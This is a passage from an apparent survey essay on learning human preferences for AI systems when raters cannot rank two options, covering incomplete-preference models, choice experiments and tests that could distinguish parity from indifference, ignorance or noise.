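In the top two rows, improving A leaves "cannot rank" near 90%, as it should if A and B are on a par. Neither Bradley-Terry nor Davidson's model can produce this pattern.

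In the table, "cannot rank" becomes more common as A improves, although one would expect it to become less common, if anything, as A gets closer to being better than B. This happens because extra frankness increases the spread of the differences as well as their sum.

The result in the last row has the same cause. A+ is better than A in one respect and worse in none, yet the model gives "cannot rank" a 24% chance, because an improvement in frankness alone counts as a small conflict. Multiplying every score by ten, which makes the person ten times as sensitive to differences, raises the share who prefer A+ only to 62%. Drago and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of conflict uses the size of the differences but ignores their signs.

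### A fitting problem with no single bowl

Training uses the same logarithmic penalty as for Bradley-Terry scores. In the Bradley-Terry model, this penalty is a convex, bowl-shaped function of the difference in score, so a learner that keeps moving downhill reaches the bottom.

The penalty for "cannot rank", by contrast, is not convex. A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint between two points than at both of them, but this penalty can. Comparing A with B gives the differences (5, −5), and comparing B with A gives (−5, 5). The penalty is 0.10 in both cases. Halfway between them is (0, 0), the comparison of two identical replies, where "cannot rank" has a probability of only 21.5% and the penalty is 1.54.

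Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, any model that meets their requirements has a penalty that is not convex for at least one of the four answers. Training can therefore settle on utilities that are better than all nearby ones but not the best overall. Part of their bound on the resulting error shrinks with more data. The rest does not, and is proportional to how often people say "cannot rank", so the answers most useful for detecting parity also make the model hard to fit. With two objectives, they can still find the best fit by splitting the problem into a limited number of convex ones. How to do this efficiently with three is an open question.

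### What unlimited answers would identify

Suppose the learner does find the best fit and has unlimited answers about a varied enough set of options. Suppose also that it is given each option's measurable features, and that each utility is a weighted sum of those features. What it can learn then depends on the number of objectives.

With one objective, the answers determine the utility. With two, they determine both utilities, but not which is which or the scale of the conflict. With three or more, they determine the sum of the utilities but leave infinitely many possibilities for the individual ones.

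Three objectives create a problem because the model uses only the sum and the spread of the differences. If brevity is added to the poem example, a reply might be 3 points franker than another, equally kind and 3 points less brief. Or it might be 1.73 points ahead on both frankness and brevity and 3.46 points behind on kindness. In both cases the differences add up to zero and have a standard deviation of 2.45. If the learner transforms every other reply's utilities in the same way, no answer will reveal the change. The learner could therefore detect that a person is torn between two replies without identifying which objectives conflict.

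The ambiguity of scale looks harmless but matters more for parity. The model makes the same predictions if the learner multiplies each utility's distance from the average by some number c and divides γ by c. Now compare two descriptions of the same person:

- The utilities are frankness and kindness, and γ is 0.5.
- The utilities are the overall scores at weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and γ is 1.25.

Moving from the first description to the second multiplies every distance from the average by 0.4, so both descriptions predict the same answers to every question, including the 64.8% for (9, 6) and B. But under the first description, neither reply beats the other on both utilities, because B is ahead of (9, 6) in kindness. Under the second, (9, 6) is better because it is ahead at both weights. The answers therefore don't determine how wide the range of permissible weights is, which is much of what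 a learner looking for parity needs to know.

Drago and colleagues fix γ by convention and note that the choice affects which trade-offs the learned system will explore. They also consider requiring that, when one option scores higher on every utility, a person should be more likely to prefer it than to say "cannot rank". This limits γ to at most about 0.71 for two objectives, which would exclude the second description but still leave a choice of ranges. With four or more objectives, no value of γ meets both this requirement and the original ones.

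### Several priorities in one person

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, connect the answers to the range of weights more directly. They study people who help design a decision rule, such as one for allocating kidneys, and who hold several priorities that each carry authority. Someone might want a runaway trolley to spare as many people as possible and also to spare their mother. If their mother is on one track and a thousand strangers are on the other, they may have no answer.

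In their model, each priority has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. When the person compares two options, the priorities that favour the first contribute evidence for it, and the priorities that favour the second contribute evidence against it. The person keeps the two totals separate. What happens next depends on two thresholds:

1. If the totals add up to less than the first threshold, nothing much is at stake and the person is indifferent.
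2. Otherwise, the person divides the difference between the totals by their sum. If the result is at least as large as the second threshold, they prefer the option with more evidence.
3. If it is smaller, they are in conflict.

People are indifferent about whether the trolley hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich, but they feel conflicted when choosing between the mother and the strangers. If both thresholds are zero and the priorities can be applied to each case separately, the model reduces to a family of models that includes Bradley-Terry.

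The table applies this to the poem replies. It divides the scores by ten and gives frankness and kindness a weight of 0.5 each.

| First reply and second reply | Evidence for the first | Evidence for the second | Difference divided by sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A+ and B | 0.275 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| (10, 3) and B | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| (9, 6) and B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
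| A+ and A | 0.025 | 0 | 1 |

With a conflict threshold of 0.4, the person cannot rank B against A, A+ or even (10, 3), but prefers (9, 6) to B. Requiring all weights from 0.3 to 0.7 to agree gives the same verdicts, because a threshold of 0.4 requires the preferred reply to stay ahead when any priority counts for up to 40% more or less than its usual weight, and 40% either side of 0.5 is the range from 0.3 to 0.7. So a learner that estimates the conflict threshold is also estimating the width of a permissible set.

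The small-improvement test works only if the indifference threshold is low. A+ and A differ so little that with a threshold above 0.025 the person would call them equal, and the test would fail at its second premise.

### The cost of forcing an answer

Flanigan and Si used simulations to find out what a learner loses when conflicted people must choose. Each simulated decision had five candidates with five known features, and the learner tried to estimate the weight a person gave each feature. It selected questions by how informative the answers would be and assumed that the answers followed the Bradley-Terry model. The researchers repeated this for 40 randomly drawn sets of weights, with both thresholds at 0.25.

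When the person was undecided, they flipped a coin, followed their most important priority that favoured one of the candidates, or chose the candidate most like themselves. The total error in the learned weights was 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. In 38 of 40 runs, people who fell back on their top priority led the learner to overrate that priority.

The decisions based on these weights were mostly good, and occasionally very bad:

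| How the undecided person chose | Average loss | Worst loss on any decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coin flip | 0.5% | 21% |
| Most important priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Most similar candidate | 2.6% | 39% |

The losses are shares of the available utility range. The forced-choice theorem of Benavoli and colleagues shows how forcing a rational person to choose can make them look error-prone, and these results show that it can also make them appear to hold values they do not hold.

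Letting people report indecision removed the distortion and reduced the number of questions needed. With both thresholds at 0.4, a learner that used these reports brought the total error in the weights below 0.05, out of a maximum of 2, after about 25 questions. After 100 questions, its error was 0.014, while a learner that forced every choice still had an error of 0.16, even though its simulated people answered exactly according to its model. A learner that discarded undecided answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, had an error of 0.34.

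The saving arises because a report of indecision limits a weight from both sides. If the conflict threshold is 0.4 and there is no noise, someone who cannot rank A and B must have a central weight on frankness between 0.3 and 0.7. With a threshold of 0.1, the weight must be between 0.45 and 0.55. A forced pick of A shows only that the weight is at least 0.5.

The learner did almost as well when it had to estimate the thresholds along with the weights. Using separate buttons for indifference and conflict instead of one for both made almost no difference, presumably because a learner given the features can usually infer which applies. Forced choices worked better only when the thresholds were so high that the person was undecided about most pairs.

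These simulated people report their indecision accurately, apart from some noise. Flanigan and Si caution that real people may overuse the "cannot rank" answer to save effort, and that the benefit may be smaller when the learner cannot choose its questions.

### Undecided votes on kidneys

Human data confirm that undecided people do not simply choose at random. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The participants knew each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. All answered the same 15 questions, but 60 had to pick a patient, while 62 could also choose to "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney".

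For each question, the researchers compared the votes for the more popular patient with those for the less popular one:

| Group | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Coin flip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forced to pick | 751 | 149 | not offered |
| Allowed to flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

In the forced group, the less popular patient received 16.6% of the votes. Discarding the other group's coin flips, as if they were missing answers, gives that patient 11.3%. Counting each flip as half a vote for each patient, as if it were a tie, gives 22.7%. If either assumption were right, its share should match the forced group's, and McElfresh and colleagues reject both at the 1% level.

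The true figure lies between the two. If the groups were otherwise alike, the people who would have flipped a coin must have picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time when forced to choose. They leaned toward one patient but would have left the choice to chance. Parity can produce such a lean. For example, raters who draw a weight uniformly from 0.3 to 0.7 pick (10, 3) over B 70.8% of the time, even though the two replies are on a par. A weak preference that people do not want to act on when a life is at stake can also produce it.

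McElfresh and colleagues turn the possible reasons for indecision into five models. A person may be undecided because:

- the options are too close in overall value;
- the options are too far apart in overall value, which the researchers include only for completeness;
- neither option is good enough;
- both options are very good;
- neither option beats the other on every feature by a required margin.

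They associate the first model with Chang's idea of parity, but the last model is closer to it. If people are undecided only because two options are close in value, and A and B have the same value, then ranking A+ against B should be exactly as easy as ranking A+ against A. In the last model, each option's score is its result on the feature where it does worst compared with the other option. A+ is still 5 points less kind than B, and B is now 5.5 points less frank than A+. With a required margin of zero, the chance of indecision is about 99% both before and after A is improved.

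In the models, undecided people who must pick sometimes reconsider until they reach a decision, and otherwise choose at random. Decided voters in the coin-flip group favoured the more popular patient 89% of the time, and random choice would give 50%, so the estimated 71% would fit a roughly even mixture of the two. This is only a rough guide, because people were probably undecided about the harder questions.

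### Paying not to choose

*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) attached a monetary cost to indecision, which a hypothetical coin flip lacks. In two laboratory experiments with 161 and 121 participants, people were shown every menu of two to five headsets drawn from a set of five. One group had to choose each time, while the other could instead select "I'm not choosing now".

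At the end, the computer drew one of the menus for each participant, who then made a final choice from it. One participant in four won the headset they had chosen and kept what was left of a cash endowment. In the first experiment, the endowment was £7, and winners lost £4 if they had changed their minds about the menu and £1 if they had put off the choice. In the second, the endowment was £8, and the deductions were £6 and 50p.

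People who could defer made more consistent choices, when they did choose, than people who had to choose. Most of those who deferred also fitted utility maximisation less well than a model of incomplete preferences, in which a person picks an option only if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu and otherwise defers. The gap in consistency narrowed during the experiment, so the people who had to choose seem to have worked out their preferences as they went along.

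Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that deferral alone cannot show that someone's preferences are incomplete. Someone who has complete preferences but is still unsure what they are could also find it worth paying to defer. In the first experiment, where participants could try out the headsets before the final choice, deferring makes financial sense for anyone who puts the chance of changing their mind above one in four. In the second, where they learned nothing new, the threshold is about one in twelve.

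Deferral is in some ways a poor sign of parity in particular. If two headsets are on a par, either choice is permissible and waiting will not reveal a better one, so a person who recognises this has little reason to pay for a delay. Paying makes more sense for someone who thinks one headset is better and hopes to find out which.

### Choosing more than one

In *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab*, Gerasimou (2021) separates the two responses by letting people choose several options at once or defer. The 282 participants each saw 50 menus of two, three or four options. Each option was a pair of £10 gift cards for local shops, cafés and restaurants. As before, one menu counted, but this time every participant received a reward.

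The payments encourage honest answers. Someone who selects everything on the menu receives one of the options at random, which suits someone who is indifferent but could leave anyone with a preference with a worse option. Someone who selects only some of the options can later take any of those without penalty, but taking any other option costs £1.20 of a £2.40 endowment. Deferring costs 30p.

After leaving out nine people who always deferred or always selected everything, the answers to menus of two were:

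| Group | Chose one | Chose both | Deferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allowed to defer | 74.5% | 13.5% | 12.0% |
| Had to choose | 83.8% | 16.2% | not offered |

If the groups were otherwise alike, about three-quarters of the people who would have deferred picked a single option when they had to choose, and the rest picked both. So even when people can pick "both", most of the indecision looks like a preference for one option.

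Forcing a choice again made people less consistent. Of those who had to choose, 3.6% were perfectly consistent with utility maximisation, allowing for indifference, compared with 12.6% of those who could defer. On average, one would have to discard 10.8 choices per participant in the forced-choice group to make the rest consistent, and 9.1 in the group that could defer.

Gerasimou then looked for the rule that came closest to each person's choices. The candidates included utility maximisation, the deferral rule from the headset study, and a third rule under which the person selects every option that nothing else on the menu beats. Under the deferral rule, selecting both options reveals indifference and deferring reveals indecision. Under the third rule, the person selects both options in either state, so distinguishing the two requires choices from other menus, as in Ok and Tserenjigmid's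 definition of indifference.

*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2026), the latest analysis of the experiment, reports that about 55% of participants fit one of these rules well. Utility maximisation is the best fit for 33%, and the two rules with incomplete preferences are the best fit for 22%. Many of the people with incomplete preferences showed both indifference and indecision, in the distinct ways that the rules predict.

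This is good evidence that some people's choices have the structure of an agreed ranking with gaps, but it does not identify the orderings behind the ranking. None of Gerasimou's rules allows for an option like the lukewarm reply C, which is permissible to pick against A or B alone but not when both are available. This pattern may be worth looking for in the existing data, since the menus of three and four gift-card pairs could reveal it.

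### Other reasons for not ranking

A learner that takes every "cannot rank" as a sign of parity will make mistakes. People may give this answer because they are tired, find the question unclear, lack information or do not want to be responsible for the outcome. Drago and colleagues recognise two sources of the answer. They study the first, a conflict between objectives, and set aside the second, which covers incomplete data, ambiguous requests and a degree of irrationality.

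The experiments show signs of several of these causes. Five of the 141 participants who could defer in Gerasimou's study did so at every menu, and another deferred at 42 of the 50. Deferring that often looks more like a habit or a plan to finish early than difficulty choosing. In the headset study, people who deferred had scored higher on a questionnaire about indecisiveness as a personality trait. In the kidney study, the extra answer was a coin flip. A participant might choose it as the fairest way to treat two patients or to avoid playing God, a motive that McElfresh and colleagues note from earlier research on moral decisions.

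Fatigue probably does not explain most of the deferrals. With two options on the menu, Gerasimou's participants took 6.2 seconds on average to defer and 6.0 seconds to pick a single option. With four options, they took 12.7 seconds to defer and 9.0 seconds to pick one. People trying to finish quickly would not have taken longer to defer, although some of the extra time may have been spent scrolling, because the option to defer was always at the bottom.

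Unclear questions are harder to rule out, because a question can leave out something that matters without anyone noticing. Flanigan and Si give the example of two goods and two recipients, where the person wants each recipient to get one. If asked only who should get the first good, the person can't answer without knowing who will get the second. Flanigan and Si prove that if people must answer such questions one at a time, their picks can contain no trace of this priority. If "cannot rank" were an option, the person might well choose it, even though they know exactly what they want.

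### Varying the size of the conflict

The four-answer model suggests a way to distinguish between a general habit of abstaining and a response to conflict. In the score for "cannot rank", β stays the same for every pair, while the other term grows with the conflict. Drago and colleagues therefore require the data to include pairs whose differences are multiples of one another.

For A and B, the differences are 5 and −5. A milder pair, (6.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 6.5), has differences of 2 and −2. Suppose one person responds only to conflict, with γ at 0.5 and β at 0, and another abstains purely from habit, with γ at 0 and β at 3.54. Both say "cannot rank" 90% of the time for A and B. For the milder pair, the first person says it only 53% of the time, while the second still says it 90% of the time. The model does not allow β above zero, which excludes the second person, but the comparison still works.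 With both pairs in the data, a learner can calculate γ from the change in how often a person says "cannot rank", and β from the abstention that γ does not explain.

The calculation assumes that every other cause of "cannot rank" answers affects both pairs equally. This might be true of tiredness if the pairs come up in random order, but it is probably not true of reluctance to take responsibility, since more depends on the choice when the options are further apart.

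Abstention due to ignorance also varies with the size of the conflict. Suppose someone believes that one weight between 0.3 and 0.7 is correct, does not know which, and declines to answer whenever a wrong pick could lose more than 1 point. A wrong pick could lose 2 points between A and B but only 0.8 in the milder pair. They would abstain on the first pair and answer on the second, so the learner would misclassify their ignorance as a conflict of values.

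A deeper difficulty is that parity does not imply that "cannot rank" should become less common as the conflict shrinks. If every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 is permissible, the milder pair is on a par too, and so is any pair with differences of t and −t, however small t is. Flanigan and Si's measure of conflict has the same property, because dividing the difference in evidence by the sum cancels the size of the gap. A person who reported parity perfectly would say "cannot rank" equally often for both pairs, unless the differences were too small to notice, and the calculation would wrongly imply that they had a strong habit of abstaining.

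Pairs without conflict are a better check for habitual abstention. The reply (9, 6) is franker and kinder than A, so a person who reports parity accurately will rank the two, while a habitual abstainer will often decline to. But the person who does not know the correct weight will also pass this check, because (9, 6) is better than A whatever the weight is.

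## Choice experiments that could tell parity apart

People may say that they cannot rank two replies because of parity, ignorance or habit, so a researcher would want to compare such reports with what people choose. Five kinds of data could help: repeated answers by one person, answers as one option improves in steps, menus of three, choices after new information, and paid options to flip a coin or wait. The table shows what to expect for the blunt A = (8, 3), the evasive B = (3, 8) and the lukewarm C = (5, 5) under these explanations:

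- Indifference: 0.5 is the only permissible weight on frankness, and the person makes no mistakes.
- Random error: the person scores each reply at a weight of 0.5 and makes Bradley-Terry errors.
- Ignorance: one weight between 0.3 and 0.7 is correct, and the person, who thinks each equally likely, picks the reply with the higher expected score.
- Disagreement: people have different fixed weights, spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7.
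- Parity: every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 is permissible, and the person draws one evenly for each choice.

| Data | Indifference | Random error | Ignorance | Disagreement | Parity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A or B, repeatedly | may vary | varies | may vary | each person always gives the same answer | varies |
| A improves in steps against B | improved A always wins | A wins more often at each step, at the same rate for every pair | improved A always wins | each person switches from B to A at most once | A wins more often at each step, but more slowly when the options conflict more |
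| C with A, with B, and with both | never picks C | picks C 38% of the time from each pair, 23% from all three | never picks C | a quarter pick C over A and another quarter over B, but nobody from all three | picks C 25% of the time from each pair, never from all three |
| A or B, with all the relevant facts | may vary | varies | settles on one reply | people still disagree | varies |
| Small fee to flip a coin or wait | pays for neither | may pay to wait, if time prevents mistakes | may pay to wait, if information is coming | pays for neither | pays for neither |

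No row of the table isolates parity, but menus of three options nearly do. Someone who sometimes picks C over A and sometimes picks C over B, but never picks C when all three are offered, is neither indifferent nor maximising an expected score. If they never pick C from twenty such menus, Bradley-Terry errors are also an unlikely explanation, because a chooser making those errors would have only about a 0.5% chance of avoiding C every time. Repeating the questions to the same person then rules out disagreement between people.

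The experiment has to give people new information because some people who don't know the correct weight guess a different one each time, and their answers match those of someone facing parity. Learning that the poet is about to enter a competition might tell an ignorant person which weight is correct, but it might also narrow the permissible range for someone who found the replies on a par, and both would then settle on A. An answer that keeps changing when the person has nothing relevant left to learn would be evidence of parity rather than ignorance.

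### Choosing the pairs

Comparing a slightly improved A with B is a poor test, because parity and Bradley-Terry errors predict almost the same percentage, and separating them would take about 275,000 answers. More extreme replies make a much better test. If the scales extend beyond zero and ten, E = (13, −2) can be a brutally frank and insulting reply, and F = (−2, 13) a flattering and false one. With weight w on frankness, E scores 15w − 2 and F scores 13 − 15w. Both score 5.5 at equal weights, as A and B do.

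Adding 0.5 to E's frankness raises its score to 15.5w − 2. It now beats F if 30.5w > 15, or w > 0.492, and the share of permissible weights above that point is

(0.7 − 0.492) / 0.4 = 0.520.

At equal weights the improvement is worth 0.25 points, so a Bradley-Terry chooser picks the improved E 56.2% of the time. With the same 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detection as before, the number of answers needed is

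(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.52 × 0.48 / 0.0417² ≈ 1,100.

At four seconds each, that is an hour and a quarter of answering instead of 300 hours.

The improvement has less effect on E and F because their conflict is three times as large. It moves the crossing point only from 0.5 to 0.492, whereas the same improvement to A moves it to 0.476. The Bradley-Terry prediction depends only on the gap in score at equal weights, so it stays the same for every pair:

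| Pair | Frankness up by 0.5 | Frankness up by 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (6.5, 4.5) and (4.5, 6.5) | 63.9% | 91.7% |
| A and B | 56.0% | 70.8% |
| E and F | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| Any of these, Bradley-Terry | 56.2% | 73.1% |

The figure of 1,100 holds only if the researcher knows how much the improvement is worth. If it were worth 0.08 points instead of 0.25, a Bradley-Terry chooser would also pick the improved E 52% of the time. Using two pairs avoids this problem. When frankness rises by 2, parity predicts 70.8% for A and B but 57.8% for E and F, while the Bradley-Terry model predicts the same percentage for both pairs, whatever that percentage is. About 210 answers on each pair would reveal the difference.

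Under a single score, extra frankness could be worth less to a reply that is already very frank. But because E and F have the same score, the improved E would then beat the original E only 57.8% of the time too, whereas under parity it always beats the original.

### Errors that grow with the conflict

A more serious objection is that people may make larger errors when the options are further apart. *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney 2026) mentions such a model, in which the chance of picking an option depends on its lead in utility divided by a measure of the distance between the options. The forced-choice theorem of Benavoli and colleagues gives the same pattern. With the error size used earlier for A and B, someone whose only permissible weight is 0.5 picks the slightly improved E over F 52.8% of the time. Under parity, the figure would be 52.0%, and it would take about 32,000 answers to tell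 the two apart. If the person's errors in applying the weight were spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, the percentages would be identical.

More choices of the same kind therefore cannot answer the objection. Some other kinds of data might:

- **Care.** Higher stakes and more time should reduce errors in applying a weight. They need not narrow the range of weights that a person accepts.
- **Correction.** The researcher shows people two of their answers that no single weight could produce and asks if they want to withdraw one. Someone who slipped has a reason to, and someone who finds the replies on a par can stand by both.
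- **Delegation.** For a small fee, a computer offers to apply a weight of 0.5 to every choice. Someone who accepts only that weight but applies it unsteadily picks B over the much franker (10, 3) about 29% of the time and loses a point on each occasion. A fee below 0.29 points would be worth paying. Someone who accepts the whole range loses nothing by picking B, so they have no reason to pay.

Delegation works only if people know they make mistakes, and correction can fail if they would rather defend an answer than admit a mistake. Someone who both withdrew answers when invited to and paid for the computer would still be a convincing case of error.

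### Repeated choices between lotteries

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 students to choose between the lotteries in each of ten pairs. A four-sided die determined how many tokens each lottery paid, with 20 tokens to the dollar. In three pairs, one lottery was at least as good on every roll. In three more, one was clearly better although it could pay less on some roll. The remaining four were hard, with neither lottery obviously better.

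In the first part of the experiment, the students saw every pair four times, spaced well apart, without being told that pairs would repeat. On one of those four occasions, they could also pay one token, worth five cents, for a computerised coin flip. In a later part, the researchers asked about seven of the pairs three times in a row, and told the students in advance that they would repeat each question. The students received the payout from only one of these choices, which the computer drew at random.

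When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of the students gave different answers to the same question at least once, and 71% still did when the repetitions came in a row. Almost all the changes involved hard pairs.

Disagreement between people cannot be the whole explanation, because the same people changed their answers. The results also count strongly against errors of a fixed size. In one easy comparison, which resembles A+ against A, the better lottery paid half a token more on average and never paid less, and only 6% of the students varied their answers. In one hard comparison, which resembles A+ against B, the average payouts differed by 7.25 tokens, but 39% varied. Indifference is also a poor explanation, because it should require lotteries of nearly equal value, and differences in estimated utility did not explain why answers varied so much more on hard pairs.

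Errors that grow with conflict fit the contrast better. They explain less well why students changed their answers when a question was repeated in a row, since a student could have given the previous answer again. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their data do not rule out a model in which a person's tastes change even between consecutive questions. In a separate experiment, they repeated one hard question with stakes ten times as high. Half of the participants still varied their answers, about as many as before, so carelessness alone does not explain the variation.

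Response times could narrow down the error theory further. In the drift diffusion model, which Agranov and Ortoleva use to represent limited rationality, a person collects noisy evidence in small steps until the total for one option reaches a threshold. The difference in utility determines the drift, or average movement per step. If the drift is 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 10, the person picks the better option 88% of the time, after about 76 steps.

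Conflict could make the choice less reliable by adding noise or by weakening the drift. Tripling the noise lowers the rate to about 56%, and the person decides after about 11 steps, because large random swings soon reach a threshold. Cutting the drift to a ninth gives the same rate, but the person takes about 100 steps. Agranov and Ortoleva designed their hard pairs after a pilot experiment in which choices between such lotteries split nearly evenly and took a long time. The slow choices fit weak drift better than extra noise, but they don't distinguish weak drift from parity, because someone weighing two equally permissible answers may also be slow.

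### Hedging

Many of the students varied their answers for a reason that is missing from the table. In a questionnaire after the experiment, 79% of those who had given different answers to questions repeated in a row said they had done so deliberately, and they typically mentioned hedging or diversification. Of all the students, 29% paid for the coin flip at least once, mostly on hard pairs. None of the five explanations predicts that anyone would pay for one.

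The poem replies show why a cautious person might prefer a coin flip between A and B to either reply. Suppose they judge every option by its score at the least favourable weight between 0.3 and 0.7. A and B each score 4.5 at worst. The coin flip has an expected score of 5.5 at every weight, because changing the weight raises one reply's score by as much as it lowers the other's. The person would therefore give up as much as a point to have the coin flip instead of A or B.

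Hedging also interferes with the small-improvement test. If only one of many repeated answers will count, the answers together work like a lottery, and the cautious person chooses the proportions that maximise the lottery's worst expected score. They pick A over B half the time, but pick the improved A+ over B only 47.6% of the time, for a worst expected score of 5.62. They would therefore seem to satisfy the premises of the small-improvement argument, even though their preferences between lotteries over replies are complete. A researcher can reduce the problem by spacing out the repetitions and not announcing them.

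Adeney tested hedging more directly with 900 online participants. In one version of the experiment, participants used a slider to combine two lotteries in any proportion, in steps of 10%. Later they used it again to combine one of the original lotteries with their own earlier mixture. The possible explanations predict different second answers:

- People who hedge made the mixture because they liked it best, so they should now put all or nearly all the weight on it.
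- People with a noisy preference for one lottery should lean the same way both times. If they gave the first lottery 70%, they should also give it more than half against the mixture.
- People who can't rank the lotteries should decline to answer both times and accept a random mixture instead.

About half of the first answers put all the weight on one lottery. Among the true mixtures that participants went on to compare, 14.8% fitted hedging, fewer than the 18.2% that random slider positions would produce. The pattern of noisy preference fitted 75.7%, but random second answers would have fitted it 68.5% of the time, given where people first set the slider. In a third version, which told participants that one of the lotteries was their own earlier choice, the share that fitted hedging rose to 23.7%, above the random level, so some people who hedged may not have recognised their mixtures.

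Adeney concludes that noise around an ordinary preference causes most mixing. The results are evidence against hedging as the main cause, but they don't exclude parity. A person who draws a permissible utility function for each choice would also count as noisy in this experiment. They would lean the same way both times, on average, because any expected-utility function that ranks one lottery above another also ranks it above a mixture of the two.

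The refusals are harder to reconcile with parity. If permissible utility functions rank two lotteries in different orders, they also rank either lottery and a mixture of the two in different orders. Someone who could not rank the first pair should therefore be unable to rank the second. Yet participants who declined the first question answered the related one 76% of the time. Adeney suggests that people lack a preference more often than they decline to answer, since they tend to like answering questions and may distrust a substitute they cannot see.

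Deliberate randomisation probably has several causes. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) introduces a payment scheme for choices under uncertainty that identifies which answers broad classes of complete preferences could produce. Answers outside that set indicate an inability to rank the options. The paper attributes deliberate randomisation to a combination of indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences. For a learner, a request for a coin flip is therefore weak evidence of parity unless other choices rule out indifference and hedging.

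### Paying to wait and ranges of indecision

Someone who is indifferent between two options has no reason to pay to delay the choice. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) used this in *Are preferences complete?* to test whether people can rank all their options. Participants chose between lotteries and could pay a small amount to postpone committing. The researchers found significant incompleteness, and the usual finding that people are risk-averse still held after allowing for it.

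The result is evidence against indifference and, if people paid consistently, against random slips. It does not rule out ignorance, and it is weak evidence for parity in particular, like the deferrals in the headset study by Costa-Gomes and colleagues.

Cettolin and Riedl, in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), looked for incomplete preferences in choices where people did not know all the odds. About half of the participants made choices that conflict with complete preferences that satisfy Certainty Independence. Under this condition, mixing two prospects with the same sure prize, in the same proportion, should not change which one is better.

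A person could violate the combination by giving up either part, so a second experiment separated the two possibilities. By Adeney's account, about 16% of participants behaved in ways compatible with both incomplete preferences and a liking for randomisation. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* also reports that probability weighting, mistakes and intransitive indifference, such as a failure to notice small differences, do not explain the pattern. The pattern fits a version of Bewley's theory of choice under uncertainty. These results rule out more alternative explanations than most of these experiments do, but they do not rule out ignorance, because the participants lacked information about the odds.

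Experimenters could use graded improvements to measure the width of the range of indecision. Feldman and Zhou (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, registered a design in which people work through lists of choices between lotteries and may defer some of the choices. The deferred choices give a range of utilities instead of a single value.

For the poem replies, one list would keep B fixed and raise A's kindness from 3. Someone who accepts weights from 0.3 to 0.7 should defer until A's kindness reaches about 5.9, when A becomes at least as good as B even at a weight of 0.3. A second list would keep A fixed and raise B's frankness. The same person should stop deferring when it reaches about 5.9, which gives the upper limit of 0.7. The two lists would recover both ends of the range if people defer exactly when their permissible weights rank the replies differently. But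 someone who knows only that the correct weight lies between 0.3 and 0.7 could defer on the same rows.

Researchers can also ask for judgements instead of choices. *Hard Choices* cites work by Messerli and Reuter from 2016 as evidence that people make the three judgements that the small-improvement argument needs. Anyone who makes all three consistently is not indifferent between the original options. Ignorance and vagueness remain possible explanations, because either could make someone unwilling to call the improved option better than the alternative.

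### Commitment

All these tests assume that choosing doesn't change the person's values, but in Chang's account it may. *Hard Choices* distinguishes given reasons, which come from facts outside the person's will, from will-based reasons, which people create by committing themselves. When the given reasons for careers in law and philosophy are on a par, someone can commit to the financial security of law. That security then counts for more than it did, and law may become the career they have most reason to choose. Someone else could commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy and have most reason to choose that.

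People can also drift into one of several options that are on a par, rather than commit to it. The *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI describes Chang's example of choosing a partner from Tom, Dick and Harry, who are on a par. Committing to Harry makes him the best person to spend one's life with, but if someone drifts into a relationship with him, he remains on a par with the others, even though the choice was intentional.

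Parity is hard to detect after a person makes a commitment. Suppose a person who accepts every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 commits to kindness, and then accepts only weights from 0.3 to 0.4. At all of these weights, B beats A, A+ and even (10, 3). The person now always chooses B, whatever improvement is made to A's frankness within the ten-point scale. A learner that started recording after the commitment would infer an ordinary strict preference for B.

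The drifter's answers may keep varying, and Chang also says people can undo a commitment at any time. Her account is compatible with both stable and unstable answers, so repetition alone cannot test it. The students' lottery choices look more like drifting, since most were still varying their answers after dozens of rounds. That isn't surprising, because few people would commit themselves to a gamble over a couple of dollars, whereas a rater who cares about honesty might well commit to frankness after a few poems.

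### The Parity Model

Chang proposes that AI should make room for such commitments. Chang's *Human in the Loop!* argues that machines that make choices for people should recognise hard choices. Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in Oxford's student newspaper, adds that the machines should present those choices to people, who can settle them by committing.

Oxford's Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project to build simplified versions. For recruitment, a system would proceed roughly as follows:

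1. Its designers program it with criteria for evaluating candidates.
2. It compares the candidates, and may find one better, find them equally good, or find them on a par.
3. If they are on a par, it flags the choice to the hiring committee instead of forcing a decision.
4. The committee decides which values matter most in the situation.
5. The answer settles the choice and changes how the system makes later comparisons.

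Another prototype, an app, uses a language model to check whether a personal decision is a hard choice, go through the values at stake, and draw out commitments that could resolve it.

Chang argues that a machine should not settle a hard choice by flipping a coin. In her view, a coin flip is always permissible when the difficulty is uncertainty, incomparability or indeterminacy, but never when the options are on a par, unless there is some outside reason such as saving time. An experiment could therefore offer people a free coin flip. Those who are indifferent should accept it, and those who recognise parity and agree with Chang should refuse. The students who paid for a coin on hard pairs count against using refusal as a test, unless they were hedging or the lotteries were not on a par.

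Wang rejects the premise and holds that arbitrary picking is permissible in at least some hard choices. Wang also objects that asking a person will often defeat the purpose of automating a decision. This second objection is stronger for a chatbot that compares replies thousands of times an hour than for a hiring committee with two finalists.

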